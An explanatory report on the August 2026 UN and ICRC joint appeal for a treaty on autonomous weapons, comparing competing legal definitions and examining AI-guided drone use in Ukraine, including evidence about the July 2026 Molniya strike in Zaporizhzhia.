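# The UN warning on autonomous weapons in active conflicts, August 2026

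## What the United Nations said on 25 August 2026

On 25 August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), issued a joint appeal on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Guterres and Spoljaric warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people, and they asked states to start negotiating a treaty. Alessandra Vellucci, director of the UN Information Service in Geneva, read the appeal aloud at a press briefing there. Mélanie Régimbal of the UN disarmament office and Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, then took questions.

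The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation that works in war zones and is independent of the UN. It promotes and helps develop international humanitarian law (IHL). IHL, also called the laws of war, limits how armies may fight. It binds every side, whoever started the war, and forbids attacks directed at civilians or soldiers who have surrendered. States agree that it applies to autonomous weapons, but Reuters noted in a report carried by The Irish Times that almost no binding international rules are written specifically for them.

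States have tried to write such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision that all the others support. Talks on autonomous weapons began there in 2014 and now take place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), whose task is to identify elements for a possible future legal instrument. In August 2026 the GGE had one week of meetings left before it was due to finish. The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh was in November 2026. Guterres and Spoljaric timed their appeal for that conference, which closed on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate.

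### The appeal, claim by claim

The text, which the ICRC published the same day, is short. Guterres and Spoljaric name no country, war or particular weapon. They also do not mention artificial intelligence, although nearly all the press coverage did.

Guterres and Spoljaric begin by writing that weapon technology has advanced at a record pace, and that the gap between what it can do and what the rules constrain has widened since their first appeal in October 2023. They offer no measure of the gap. Régimbal added a little detail when she told reporters that autonomous capabilities were becoming cheaper and easier to build into existing weapons. Guterres and Spoljaric attribute the rising danger to civilians to "advanced technologies employed on the battlefield", a phrase broad enough to include remotely piloted drones and guided missiles. They mention autonomous weapons only afterwards, as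 a "further escalation" that reduces human control over the use of force. They refer to the "development and use" of these weapons, which takes it as given that armies use them, but they do not say how often, where, or against whom.

The "moral red line" is the autonomous targeting of humans by machines. In the sentence that most newspapers quoted, the two leaders said the world was close to crossing this line, which implies that, as far as they knew, machines were not already choosing people as targets. In 2023 they had called it a line "that we must not cross", without estimating how near it was. The line depends on what a weapon targets, so it does not cover every autonomous weapon that kills people. Gisel pointed out at the briefing that navies have long used autonomous defensive weapons on ships, and that these had caused casualties among combatants. A ship's gun that fires on an incoming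 aircraft may well kill the pilot, but the gun is targeting the aircraft.

Guterres and Spoljaric warn that if states fail to act, future generations will inherit a world in which accountability is "increasingly elusive", because it will be harder to establish who was responsible for errors and breaches of the rules. They do not claim that the law has already stopped working. In their 2023 appeal, the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, they insisted that states and individuals remain accountable for any violation. The two statements are compatible if the main problem is proof. The law still makes someone responsible, but an investigator may be unable to trace a death back through the software to a person's decision. Guterres made a similar point in a June 2025 report, where he said that international law holds states and individuals responsible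 and that AI may "obfuscate the linearity of this process". The phrase appears in UNRIC's *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, an explainer from a UN information centre.

The remark about weapons that "make it easier to wage war" is a single sentence near the end, with no supporting argument. Guterres and Spoljaric gave the reasoning in their 2023 text, where they suggested that autonomous weapons create a perception of lower risk to a country's own forces and to civilians, which may lower the threshold for entering a conflict. That is a conjecture about how political leaders weigh risks, and they worded it as one in 2023, but the 2026 remark leaves out the qualification.

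They want states to agree on a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it, with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Gisel told reporters that the ICRC was not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons. *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, an Agence France-Presse (AFP) story by Larson (2026), reports that he wanted bans on two categories. These were unpredictable weapons, whose operators cannot adequately anticipate the effects of the force they unleash, and anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which target human beings directly. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposed limits on where and for how long they may operate and on the force they may use. The 2023 text had a longer list, which included limits on the types of target and a requirement that people be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off. The 2026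 text has no equivalent of the 2023 sentence calling it "unacceptably dangerous" to let machine-learning algorithms control autonomous weapons.

Guterres and Spoljaric also changed the timetable. In 2023 they had asked states to finish negotiating by 2026, but in 2026 they asked them to begin, without setting a date for finishing. Régimbal said at the briefing that states had not yet started to negotiate and that, even if they agreed to, the process was unlikely to be quick.

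The delay stems from a disagreement about whether new law is necessary. Russia, the United States and others have opposed a new binding instrument, arguing that existing law is sufficient. Guterres and Spoljaric responded in 2023 that although IHL already prohibits certain weapons and restricts the use of all others, without a specific agreement each state can decide for itself what those general rules mean for autonomous weapons. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on states wanting a common interpretation, and a government that benefits from the ambiguity has little reason to give it up. In 2026 the two leaders instead credited states with "significant progress" towards a shared understanding of the human judgement and control that the law requires, and urged them not to waste it.

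### The press briefing

Reporters asked whether any of this was already happening, and Gisel's answers look inconsistent. According to the UN's summary, *UN Geneva press briefing chaired by Alessandra Vellucci, Director, UN Information Service*, he said there was no confirmed evidence that anyone had used fully autonomous weapons to target human beings, although things were moving in that direction. But AFP quoted him as saying that autonomous weapons "are already used in the battlefield", and in "broader environments" than before, which increased the risk to civilians. In the UN's video report, *Autonomous weapon controls*, he said that "weapons of this kind already exist."

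Both answers can be true, because they concern different targets. For decades, anti-missile systems on warships have selected and fired at objects without a human choosing them. Nobody had confirmed a case in which a machine selected a person. The phrase about broader environments is worrying because the same kind of autonomy on land would operate among more civilians than a missile-defence gun does at sea. Gisel listed what can go wrong after activation: a combatant surrenders or is wounded, which makes attacking him unlawful, civilians enter the area, or the weapon encounters a situation nobody foresaw.

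Gisel's statement that there is "no confirmed evidence" also does not establish that no such attack has occurred. He noted that an operator can use some weapons either by remote control or autonomously. Wreckage and video from a strike may not show which mode was in use, and the army that launched the weapon has no obvious reason to disclose it.

One journalist asked about a case in Ukraine in which an AI-guided autonomous weapon had allegedly killed three civilians. Neither official would comment on the case, but both objected to the question's wording. Régimbal explained that designers can use AI in an autonomous weapon, but the two are not the same thing, and Gisel added that a weapon can be autonomous without AI. She also declined to tie the appeal to a single war, saying that the risks were global and did not come only from the most technologically advanced armies.

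### How the press reported it

The news agencies differed in how they reported whether autonomous weapons are already in use. The headline of the Associated Press (AP) story in Fortune, *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target and kill humans* (2026), follows the appeal closely, but the text says that the UN and the Red Cross "haven't confirmed use on the battlefield". This is right for weapons that target people, but if it refers to autonomous weapons in general, it conflicts with what Gisel told reporters the same morning. Reuters drew the distinction best. Its reporters wrote that some armies already use fully autonomous weapons, such as anti-missile systems on warships, that no use against human targets is known, and that weapons able to kill people without human involvement could soon appear in conflicts. They also distinguished fully autonomous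 weapons from the "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" that armies have used in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf.

Other outlets were less precise. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) described the 2023 appeal as a call to ban autonomous weapons by 2026, although the appeal itself called for a partial ban and restrictions. Semafor, reporting on Guterres's demand for a ban on "killer robots", said that fully autonomous weapons "are already in use", citing a report that Ukraine had killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024. That may turn out to be correct, but Gisel said nobody had confirmed that autonomous weapons had been used to target people.

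Guterres and Spoljaric asserted that a race towards greater autonomy in weapons is under way, that autonomous weapons are in use in some form, and that machines are close to targeting humans. The UN did not say that the use of autonomous weapons against people was growing. The only official who described the weapons' use as spreading was Gisel, who speaks for the ICRC and not for the UN. Régimbal, who does speak for the UN, argued that states should act while such weapons "have not yet proliferated beyond control". No one at the briefing claimed or ruled out that a machine had selected and killed a person, in Ukraine or anywhere else. Eight weeks later, Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, still treated the matter as open. Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) quotes him asking journalists in New York, "Are we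 going to let machines target and kill human beings?"

### Earlier UN warnings, and another in August

Some of the confusion came from within the UN. On 15 June 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, gave his *Global Update* to the 62nd Human Rights Council. He described drone attacks in Sudan and Ukraine, said drone warfare was creating "a new circle of hell" in several other places, and recalled that the UN had warned for years against lethal autonomous weapons. "This reality is now upon us," he said. Taken alone, that sentence implies that the world had already crossed the line that Guterres and Spoljaric, ten weeks later, described as just ahead. But Türk gave no example of an autonomous weapon. In the UN's transcript, *HRC 62* (2026), the evidence around the sentence consists of drone strikes, including those that had killed more than 1,000 civilians in Sudan between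 January and May, and he did not say that any of these drones had chosen its own target. Deutsche Welle's report, *UN calls for drone regulation in conflict zones* (Ford, 2026), then conflated the two by referring to "autonomous weapons systems such as drones", although many drones have a human pilot from launch to impact.

Guterres spoke next, on 6 July, at the opening of a UN conference in Geneva on the governance of civilian AI. In the official text, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he said that the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield and that international law must ban "killer robots", meaning machines that select a target and take a life without human control and judgement. He did not say that such machines were in use. The UN's video service wrote in its description of the event, *Geneva / Global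 Dialogue on AI Governance Opening* (2026), that "killer robots" were "already the norm" on the battlefield, but nothing in the speech supports this.

Guterres had already called for a ban in 2025, in almost the same words, in a video message that the UN titled *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*. That call is consistent with the milder-sounding "prohibitions and restrictions" of August 2026. In a report of 6 August 2024, summarised in Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots* (2024), he had asked for a treaty that would prohibit weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons. When he says "ban" in a speech, he usually means the proposed prohibition.

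The UN did issue a separate warning in August 2026, about attacks by drones that people were still flying. Euronews' *Russian drones threaten civilians and aid work in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Tom Fletcher, the UN's emergency relief coordinator, spoke in Kyiv on 19 August after visiting Kherson, a front-line city where Russian forces routinely use drones to hunt civilians, vehicles and public transport. According to JURIST's *UN humanitarian chief warns increased drone use against civilians* (2026), 70 percent of the wounded patients at one hospital had survived drone attacks. UN human rights monitors had counted an estimated 437 civilians killed and 2,610 injured across Ukraine in July, the highest monthly toll since May 2022. Fletcher, too, said accountability was slipping away, but he attributed this to the growing distance between remote pilots and their victims.

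## What counts as an autonomous weapon

The drones that hunt civilians in Kherson have human pilots, so no definition now in use counts them as autonomous weapons. Many other weapons are harder to classify. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a survey from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, uses a formula that governments mostly accept: an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets" by itself ("engage" is the military word for attack). But governments disagree about what selecting a target means and whether a weapon counts if someone can still switch it off. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which prepares briefings for US legislators, reported in March that international forums still had no agreed definition. The GGE adopted a working one by consensus on 4 September, the last day of its final session.

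### The definitions in use

The UN and the ICRC write "apply force" where others write "engage", with the same meaning. According to a 2021 ICRC position paper, a person activates the weapon, and it strikes when information its sensors collect from the surroundings matches a "target profile", a general description such as the shape of a tank or the heat of an engine. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, exactly what it will hit, or exactly when and where. A practical test for any weapon is whether the user knew which object it was going to strike.

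The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". This includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, as long as they need no further input to attack. Weapons meant to strike only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected are classed as semi-autonomous. This class includes terminal guidance and most fire-and-forget missiles, which steer themselves after a soldier launches them at a chosen target. The 2023 version of the directive dropped the word "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator", but the department defines an operator as a person, so, as the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) observes, the assessment is still a human one.

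That wording may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Tan (2026) argued for a lighter revision in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complaining that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

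The GGE went through several drafts of its definition. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) records that the July 2024 draft described a weapon that "after activation, can select and engage a target". Delegates then spent much of their September 2025 session arguing about whether to add the word "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners who follow the talks. Each added function narrows the definition, because a weapon has to perform all of them to count.

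The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put "identify" back into the next draft. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that he also added a sentence to stop the word from narrowing the scope. The draft, *Rolling text* (2025) by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), describes a combination of weapons and other components able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator taking part in those steps. Under the added sentence, a weapon still counts if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. Without it, a government could have argued that its programmers had already identified the target. A bill before the U.S. Congress has almost the same list but uses "or" instead of "and" ("identify, select, or engage"). Read literally, it would cover a gun turret that recognises targets and then waits for a soldier to fire.

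The wording changed again in the GGE's last week. A few hours before the group adopted its report, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding of the definition in paragraph 25. According to the United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. The paragraph makes an exception where the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the target, or a "specific group of targets" such as a particular formation. The exception does not apply if the weapon picks objects from a category.

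Several delegations disliked the exception, which was meant for fire-and-forget missiles. At a sitting earlier that week, Ireland's delegate called it a loophole, because the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment of the target becomes (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, transcript). Bangladesh's delegate preferred "group of specific targets", which would require a human to have determined each target in the group. In den Bosch kept his own word order and relied on the statement he had read out, which is a weaker safeguard than words in the text. Türkiye put on record that it regarded the whole paragraph as descriptive and open to later revision.

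China has proposed a much narrower definition. In a position paper of April 2018, Chinese diplomats listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon. It carries a lethal payload, it works without human intervention or control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 they used much the same list to describe the "unacceptable" weapons that China would be willing to prohibit. Few armies would want a weapon that they could not stop and that attacked regardless of the target, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a ban on these terms would change very little. China nevertheless joined the consensus on the GGE's report, and its delegate welcomed the result at a meeting a week later, according to the United Nations'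 *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### The steps of an attack

Breaking an attack into six steps helps show what these definitions include. A person or machine has to find an object, identify it (as a tank and not a tractor, say), select it as the target, decide to attack it, carry out the strike, and call the strike off if circumstances change. In the table below, "human" means a person performs the step with this particular target in view. A loitering munition is a small flying bomb that circles an area until it has a target, then dives into that target.

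| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Loitering munition with an operator | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Human, watching video | Human, watching video | Human or software | Software, from many sensors | Software or a simple sensor |
| Identify | Human | Human | Human, often with software's help | Software proposes, human checks | Software or a simple sensor |
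| Select | Human | Human | Human | Software ranks, human chooses | Weapon |
| Decide | Human | Human | Human | Human | No separate decision: a match triggers the strike |
| Strike | Human steers to impact | Software steers the last stretch | Software steers the dive | Human, using a separate weapon | Weapon |
| Call off | Human, while the radio link holds | Human, only if the link survives | Human, in many models until late in the dive | Human, if the separate weapon allows it | Human, only if the weapon has a link or an off switch |

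The rows for selecting and deciding matter most. A drone with terminal guidance may fly its last few hundred metres with no working radio link and no human control, but a human has already picked out the target. In an autonomous weapon, selecting the target and deciding to strike it become a single step. The last human decision is to activate the weapon, perhaps hours before the strike and with no target in sight.

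The term "loitering munition" describes how a weapon flies, but doesn't specify who chooses the target. The table shows the type whose operator watches the video and approves the attack, but some models can attack without that approval.

Decision-support systems are the easiest to confuse with autonomous weapons. Reports of software that proposes targets, in Gaza and elsewhere, have led policymakers to pay more attention to these systems. SIPRI treats them as a separate subject because humans still decide whether to attack. Whether the two are separate in practice depends on how an army connects its equipment. Suppose that one drone films a road, a program on a server picks out a vehicle, and a second drone hits it. If nobody approves the target in between, these devices together make up an autonomous weapon, even though none of them does the whole job. The GGE's phrase about a "combination"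 of weapons and components is wide enough to cover this arrangement. CSIS wants the US definition to cover it too, by treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If a person approves the target but has only seconds to look at it, a human has formally made the decision, but whether that is enough depends on the standard of human control one applies.

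### Autonomy without AI, and AI without autonomy

The definitions concern who or what picks the target, not the technology used, so a weapon can be autonomous without AI, as Gisel remarked. A mechanical trigger can pick the target, and so can a few fixed rules, such as firing at anything that approaches a ship above a certain speed. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes a US defence official who made the same point when the directive was last revised, saying that "not all autonomous weapon systems will incorporate AI-enabled capabilities".

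AI widens the range of things a weapon can recognise. Decades ago, engineers could already write rules for detecting a missile coming in low over the sea or a radar broadcasting on a known frequency, because both stand out clearly. A truck under trees, or a person with a rifle among people without rifles, is harder to distinguish. Image recognition trained on thousands of examples makes weapons against such targets possible, though not necessarily reliable. This is why AI keeps coming up in discussions of the moral red line even though the definitions leave it out.

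Régimbal made the converse point that a weapon can use AI without being autonomous. AI can hold a drone steady, navigate when satellite signals are jammed, keep a camera locked on a vehicle the pilot has marked, or sort through surveillance footage, and in each case a human may still choose the target. The journalist who asked her about three civilians killed in Ukraine had described the weapon as both AI-guided and autonomous, but AI guidance concerns how the weapon found its way and does not establish that it was autonomous.

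### Hard cases

A sea mine is the simplest device that might qualify. A crew lays it, and weeks later it explodes when a hull touches it or when a ship's magnetic field or engine noise sets it off, without anyone having chosen that ship. It is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's test, and the ICRC has described mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive explicitly exempts mines. Under the GGE's wording, the answer may depend on the disputed word "identify". A mine that explodes on contact does not identify its target, but the US Navy's now-retired Captor mine detected the sound of a submarine, distinguished it from a surface ship and released a torpedo. Many mines meet China's condition that nobody can stop them, but they fall outside its definition because they do not learn.

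The ship's guns that Gisel mentioned are a clearer case. The best known is the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that the US Navy has carried since 1980. In its automatic mode it searches for incoming missiles, identifies those that threaten the ship and fires, because a missile skimming the waves may leave the crew only seconds to react. The ICRC, the Pentagon and the GGE would all count it as autonomous, but China would not, because a sailor can switch it off. The Pentagon requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development begins, but it exempts supervised ones like the Phalanx that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base, if they fire only at equipment ("materiel").

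A defensive weapon designed to hit equipment can still kill people. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery, a ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, classified a British Tornado jet over the Iraqi border as an incoming missile. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. This was not an autonomous attack, because soldiers gave the order, but they were acting on an incorrect identification made by software.

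Whether a munition that homes on radar signals counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how it is used. If a pilot detects a particular air-defence radar and fires a missile at it, the pilot has selected the target and the missile only steers. The Pentagon would call this semi-autonomous, and the GGE's exception would apply. The Israeli Harpy has a similar sensor, but its crew launch it towards an area where they expect to find radars. It circles for hours until a radar that matches its stored signals switches on, then dives into it. The crew may never learn which radar they destroyed. The Harpy would count as an autonomous weapon under all the definitions except China's.

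A drone sent to attack an airfield is the hardest to classify, because the answer depends on the orders. If the commander has marked one bomber on a satellite photograph and the drone matches its sensor image to that picture, this is terminal guidance. If the order is to hit anything that looks like a bomber, the drone selects the target, and In den Bosch's statement puts it inside the GGE's definition. An intermediate case is a commander who knows of six bombers parked on the runway and does not mind which one the drone hits. The Pentagon could call the six a specific target group, and the GGE's exception would probably cover them as a formation that people had identified. The weapon is still autonomous on a strict reading of the ICRC's test, since nobody knows which bomber it will strike. Ireland's objection also applies, because the bombers could take off and a relief plane could land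 before the drone arrives, so that the commander's choice no longer matches what is on the runway.

### "Fully" autonomous, and aimed at people

The ICRC, the Pentagon and the GGE all define autonomous weapons without the word "fully", which appears mainly in speeches and news reports. Reuters called anti-missile systems on warships fully autonomous to distinguish weapons that select their own targets from those that assist a human. Others use the term to mean that nobody is supervising the weapon or could intervene, which is close to China's definition. A Phalanx supervised by a sailor who can switch it off is fully autonomous only in Reuters's sense.

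According to the UN Information Service's summary, Gisel told reporters that there was no confirmed evidence of fully autonomous weapons targeting human beings. He did not explain which sense of "fully autonomous" he meant. He probably meant the same as Reuters, because the ICRC makes no exception for supervised weapons. If he meant the stricter sense, his statement would be much less reassuring, because there could still have been confirmed attacks on people by weapons that selected their targets while an operator supervised.

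The GGE's text calls the weapons "lethal" but does not require them to kill, so it also covers weapons that destroy only objects. Panama's delegate rejected a proposal to limit the paragraph to weapons that kill, arguing that the word "lethal" has no basis in IHL, which protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property. Later in the same sitting, South Korea's delegate wanted to add a reference to lethal force. The ICRC's and the Pentagon's definitions also cover weapons that destroy only objects, and a further test is needed to determine when a machine is targeting a human being.

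In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked the group to prohibit weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The first criterion closely follows the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The prohibition would cover a munition that searches for body heat but not one that searches for tanks. A drone programmed to find motorcycles would be harder to classify. Its target profile represents a machine, but the words "otherwise represents" might cover it because the rider is plainly the intended target.

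The ICRC separates people from objects because their legal status changes in different ways. A tank or a military radar is very likely to be a lawful target whenever the weapon finds it, but a soldier who has just surrendered may look to a sensor much like one who is still fighting. Some objects also change status, such as a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops, so the ICRC also asked the GGE to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships.

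One example, such as the Phalanx, is enough to support Gisel's statement that autonomous weapons are already in use. To confirm that one has targeted a person, an investigator would need to know that its target profile represented people and that it selected the victim itself in that strike. The GGE defines autonomous weapons by capability, so a drone that can either select its own targets or follow a pilot's commands counts as one even while a pilot is flying it. An army could therefore send thousands of autonomous weapons to the front and still have a human choose every person they killed.

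## Autonomous drones in Russia's war in Ukraine

In Ukraine, people still choose most of the targets that drones hit. The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small machine that a pilot steers by radio while watching video from its camera. Near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, FPV attacks along the roads caused 70 percent of the injuries to Ukrainian soldiers and civilians, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, repeated his figure. The figure comes from one unnamed medical facility and does not show how many of the injuries involved drones with AI guidance.

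### Why jamming leads to autonomy

An FPV drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands and the other sending back video. Jammers overpower these signals with radio noise. Both armies mount jammers on vehicles and around their positions, so the link is most likely to fail close to the target. Flying low can also break the link, because hills and buildings block the signals.

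Russian developers have sought to get round the problem by fitting cheaper drones with fibre-optic cable, which replaces the radio link and unrolls behind the drone as it flies. The Institute for the Study of War reports that some of these drones can relay signals to others, extending the range of tactical drones to as much as 60 kilometres. The cable keeps the pilot in control until impact, but it adds weight and can snag or break.

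Drones can instead carry software that finishes the attack without an operator. Ukraine developed drones with machine vision (software that interprets the camera's picture) because so many drones were losing their signal before they reached a target (Institute for the Study of War, 2025). Russia began using machine vision in the second half of 2023, on a loitering munition called the Lancet-3. In June 2025, the institute did not consider such drones fully AI-enabled, because they could not tell targets apart and still relied on people to do it.

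If the pilot can see the target before jamming cuts the link, terminal guidance is enough, and the drone does not need to select its own target. The pressure to let drones select targets comes from those beyond the point where the link fails, such as supply trucks far behind the front, whose position nobody knows at launch. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, had been promoting medium-range drones to attack Russian supply routes. Kyiv Independent's *'Hell is beginning'* quotes his claim that the ministry had ordered 300 percent more of them, or four times as many, in the first four months of 2026 than in all of 2025. He gave no absolute number.

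Fedorov expected Russia to find a defence against these drones eventually, and he wanted autonomy ready when it did. In June 2026 he told a Ukrainian broadcaster that the next step was for "cheap drones" to search for targets and destroy them, according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*. A year earlier, he had said that fully autonomous drones might still be years away, RBC-Ukraine reported. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worried that incentives like these would end human targeting entirely.

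### Terminal guidance: how well it works and how widely armies use it

With terminal guidance, the pilot finds a vehicle on the screen and locks the software onto it, and the software then follows the vehicle in the camera's picture. This was the state of the art in March 2025, when Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who now works at CSIS, said that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine. GZERO Media interviewed her about her new CSIS report and published the interview as *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*.

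Bondar's report estimated that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. These figures are only a rough indication, because hit rates vary with jamming, weather and the pilot's skill. If they are approximately right, an army that used to send five or more drones at a truck can send one or two. That would explain why both sides want the software, whether or not they intend to let it choose targets.

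Ukraine's government has since tested such systems from seven companies under the same conditions. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes the trial, which the ministry ran with Brave1, the country's defence innovation cluster. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. To pass, a company had to hit the vehicle in two out of three attempts. Six did, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

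The ministry called this final phase "fully autonomous mode", but insisted that a human still decides on each strike. The OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), an entry of 8 September in a database of AI incidents, went further and described drones that detect and strike moving targets autonomously. The companies demonstrated terminal guidance, provided that in combat a pilot confirms the target before letting go of the controls. The ministry described a course with a single vehicle, so passing is little evidence that the software could tell an armoured car from a delivery van.

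The ministry reported that units were striking targets with more than 70 systems based on AI and computer vision, and that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of 2026. It did not publish the starting number, so it is unclear how significant the increase is. A rise from a few dozen strikes a month to a few hundred, for example, would be a minor change in a war fought with this many drones.

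Automation has gone furthest in air defence, where the targets are other drones. UNITED24 Media, a government-backed Ukrainian outlet, reports in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that small interceptor drones accounted for nearly 30 percent of aerial kills in 2026, with success rates of up to 95 percent when they had AI assistance. Fedorov used the same figure for a different measure, telling Online.UA that Brave1 had automated 95 percent of the process of intercepting a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. An operator still selects the Shahed on a screen and orders the attack. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine tests AI-powered turret to shoot down Russian drones* describes a gun that finds and tracks incoming drones automatically but fires only when a soldier presses a button. Even if Ukraine removed the button, the gun would be the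 same sort of autonomous weapon as the Phalanx, firing at uncrewed machines.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Zaporizhzhia is a city in south-eastern Ukraine, about 14 kilometres from the front. In July 2026 Russian drones hit gas stations there 54 times in 24 days and killed four people, the acting mayor told CNN.

On 6 July a group of about six Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing attack drones that Russia produces in large numbers, flew at the city. One headed for a gas station but failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

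In an investigation published on 24 August, the day before the joint appeal, The New York Times reported that the drone had flown without a pilot and had chosen its final target itself. This is almost certainly the case that a journalist raised at the Geneva briefing. The Times relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this Molniya and of others that struck the city. *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, gives their reasons. The drones carried video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the six was transmitting. Inside the wreckage the investigators found Jetson Orin modules, small computers that the US company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. The modules were not encrypted, so the investigators could examine stored images of the terrain, which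 would help a drone stay on course, and code that indicated what kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack.

From this they reconstructed the attack. An operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. As it approached, its software was meant to find a type of object it had been trained to recognise, probably a propane tank, and steer the drone into it. Local air defence officers told the Times that Russia had focused these tests on fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, but that they did not know why.

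### How good the evidence is

The individual findings are weaker than the headlines suggested. Several kinds of drone could lack an antenna. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), a trade-press report, points out that a drone can fly to preset coordinates using decades-old autopilot technology, without a pilot or radio. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable does not need to transmit by radio either, but it would leave cable in the wreckage, and none of the accounts mentions any.

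The computer is evidence that the Molniya does more than fly to coordinates, since that wouldn't require one. But an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, used the same module to navigate through jamming by comparing the camera's view with stored pictures of the ground. A Molniya could use this method all the way to a fixed point without selecting a target. The case for autonomous targeting therefore depends mostly on the recognition code.

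The code is good evidence of what the software could do, but DroneXL calls it proof of what the hardware was doing. It is an inference that the software had picked out a propane tank before this particular drone hit the wall, and DroneXL itself says tanks were "most likely" the target. It is also unclear whether the code came from the drone that killed the three civilians, because several drones took part in the attack and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* mentions unencrypted modules from "this attack" and from intact test drones.

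Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article. Neither Meduza nor The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that anyone outside Ukraine had examined the code. The investigators are Ukrainian, and Ukraine has reason to publicise a Russian atrocity and to press for tighter controls on chip exports to Russia. That does not make their findings wrong, but it would be worth asking an independent laboratory to check them.

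Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. It told the Times that it does not sell them in Russia, that resellers offer them widely, and that it cannot track where each one goes. Nvidia's confirmation does not establish what the modules did. Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports any response from Russia.

The timing supports the Ukrainian account, which was not devised after the three civilians died. On 3 July, three days before their deaths, Beskrestnov reported that a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna had struck a Ukrainian facility. He concluded that Russia was using its experience with the V2U to train the software. The Times also reported that Russia had begun AI-guided test flights with the Molniya in May, after months of similar tests with the V2U, and that a human had still picked the objective on some V2U flights. UNITED24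 Media had earlier described a Russian drone, then in limited combat testing, that could hunt for targets without satellite navigation or an operator.

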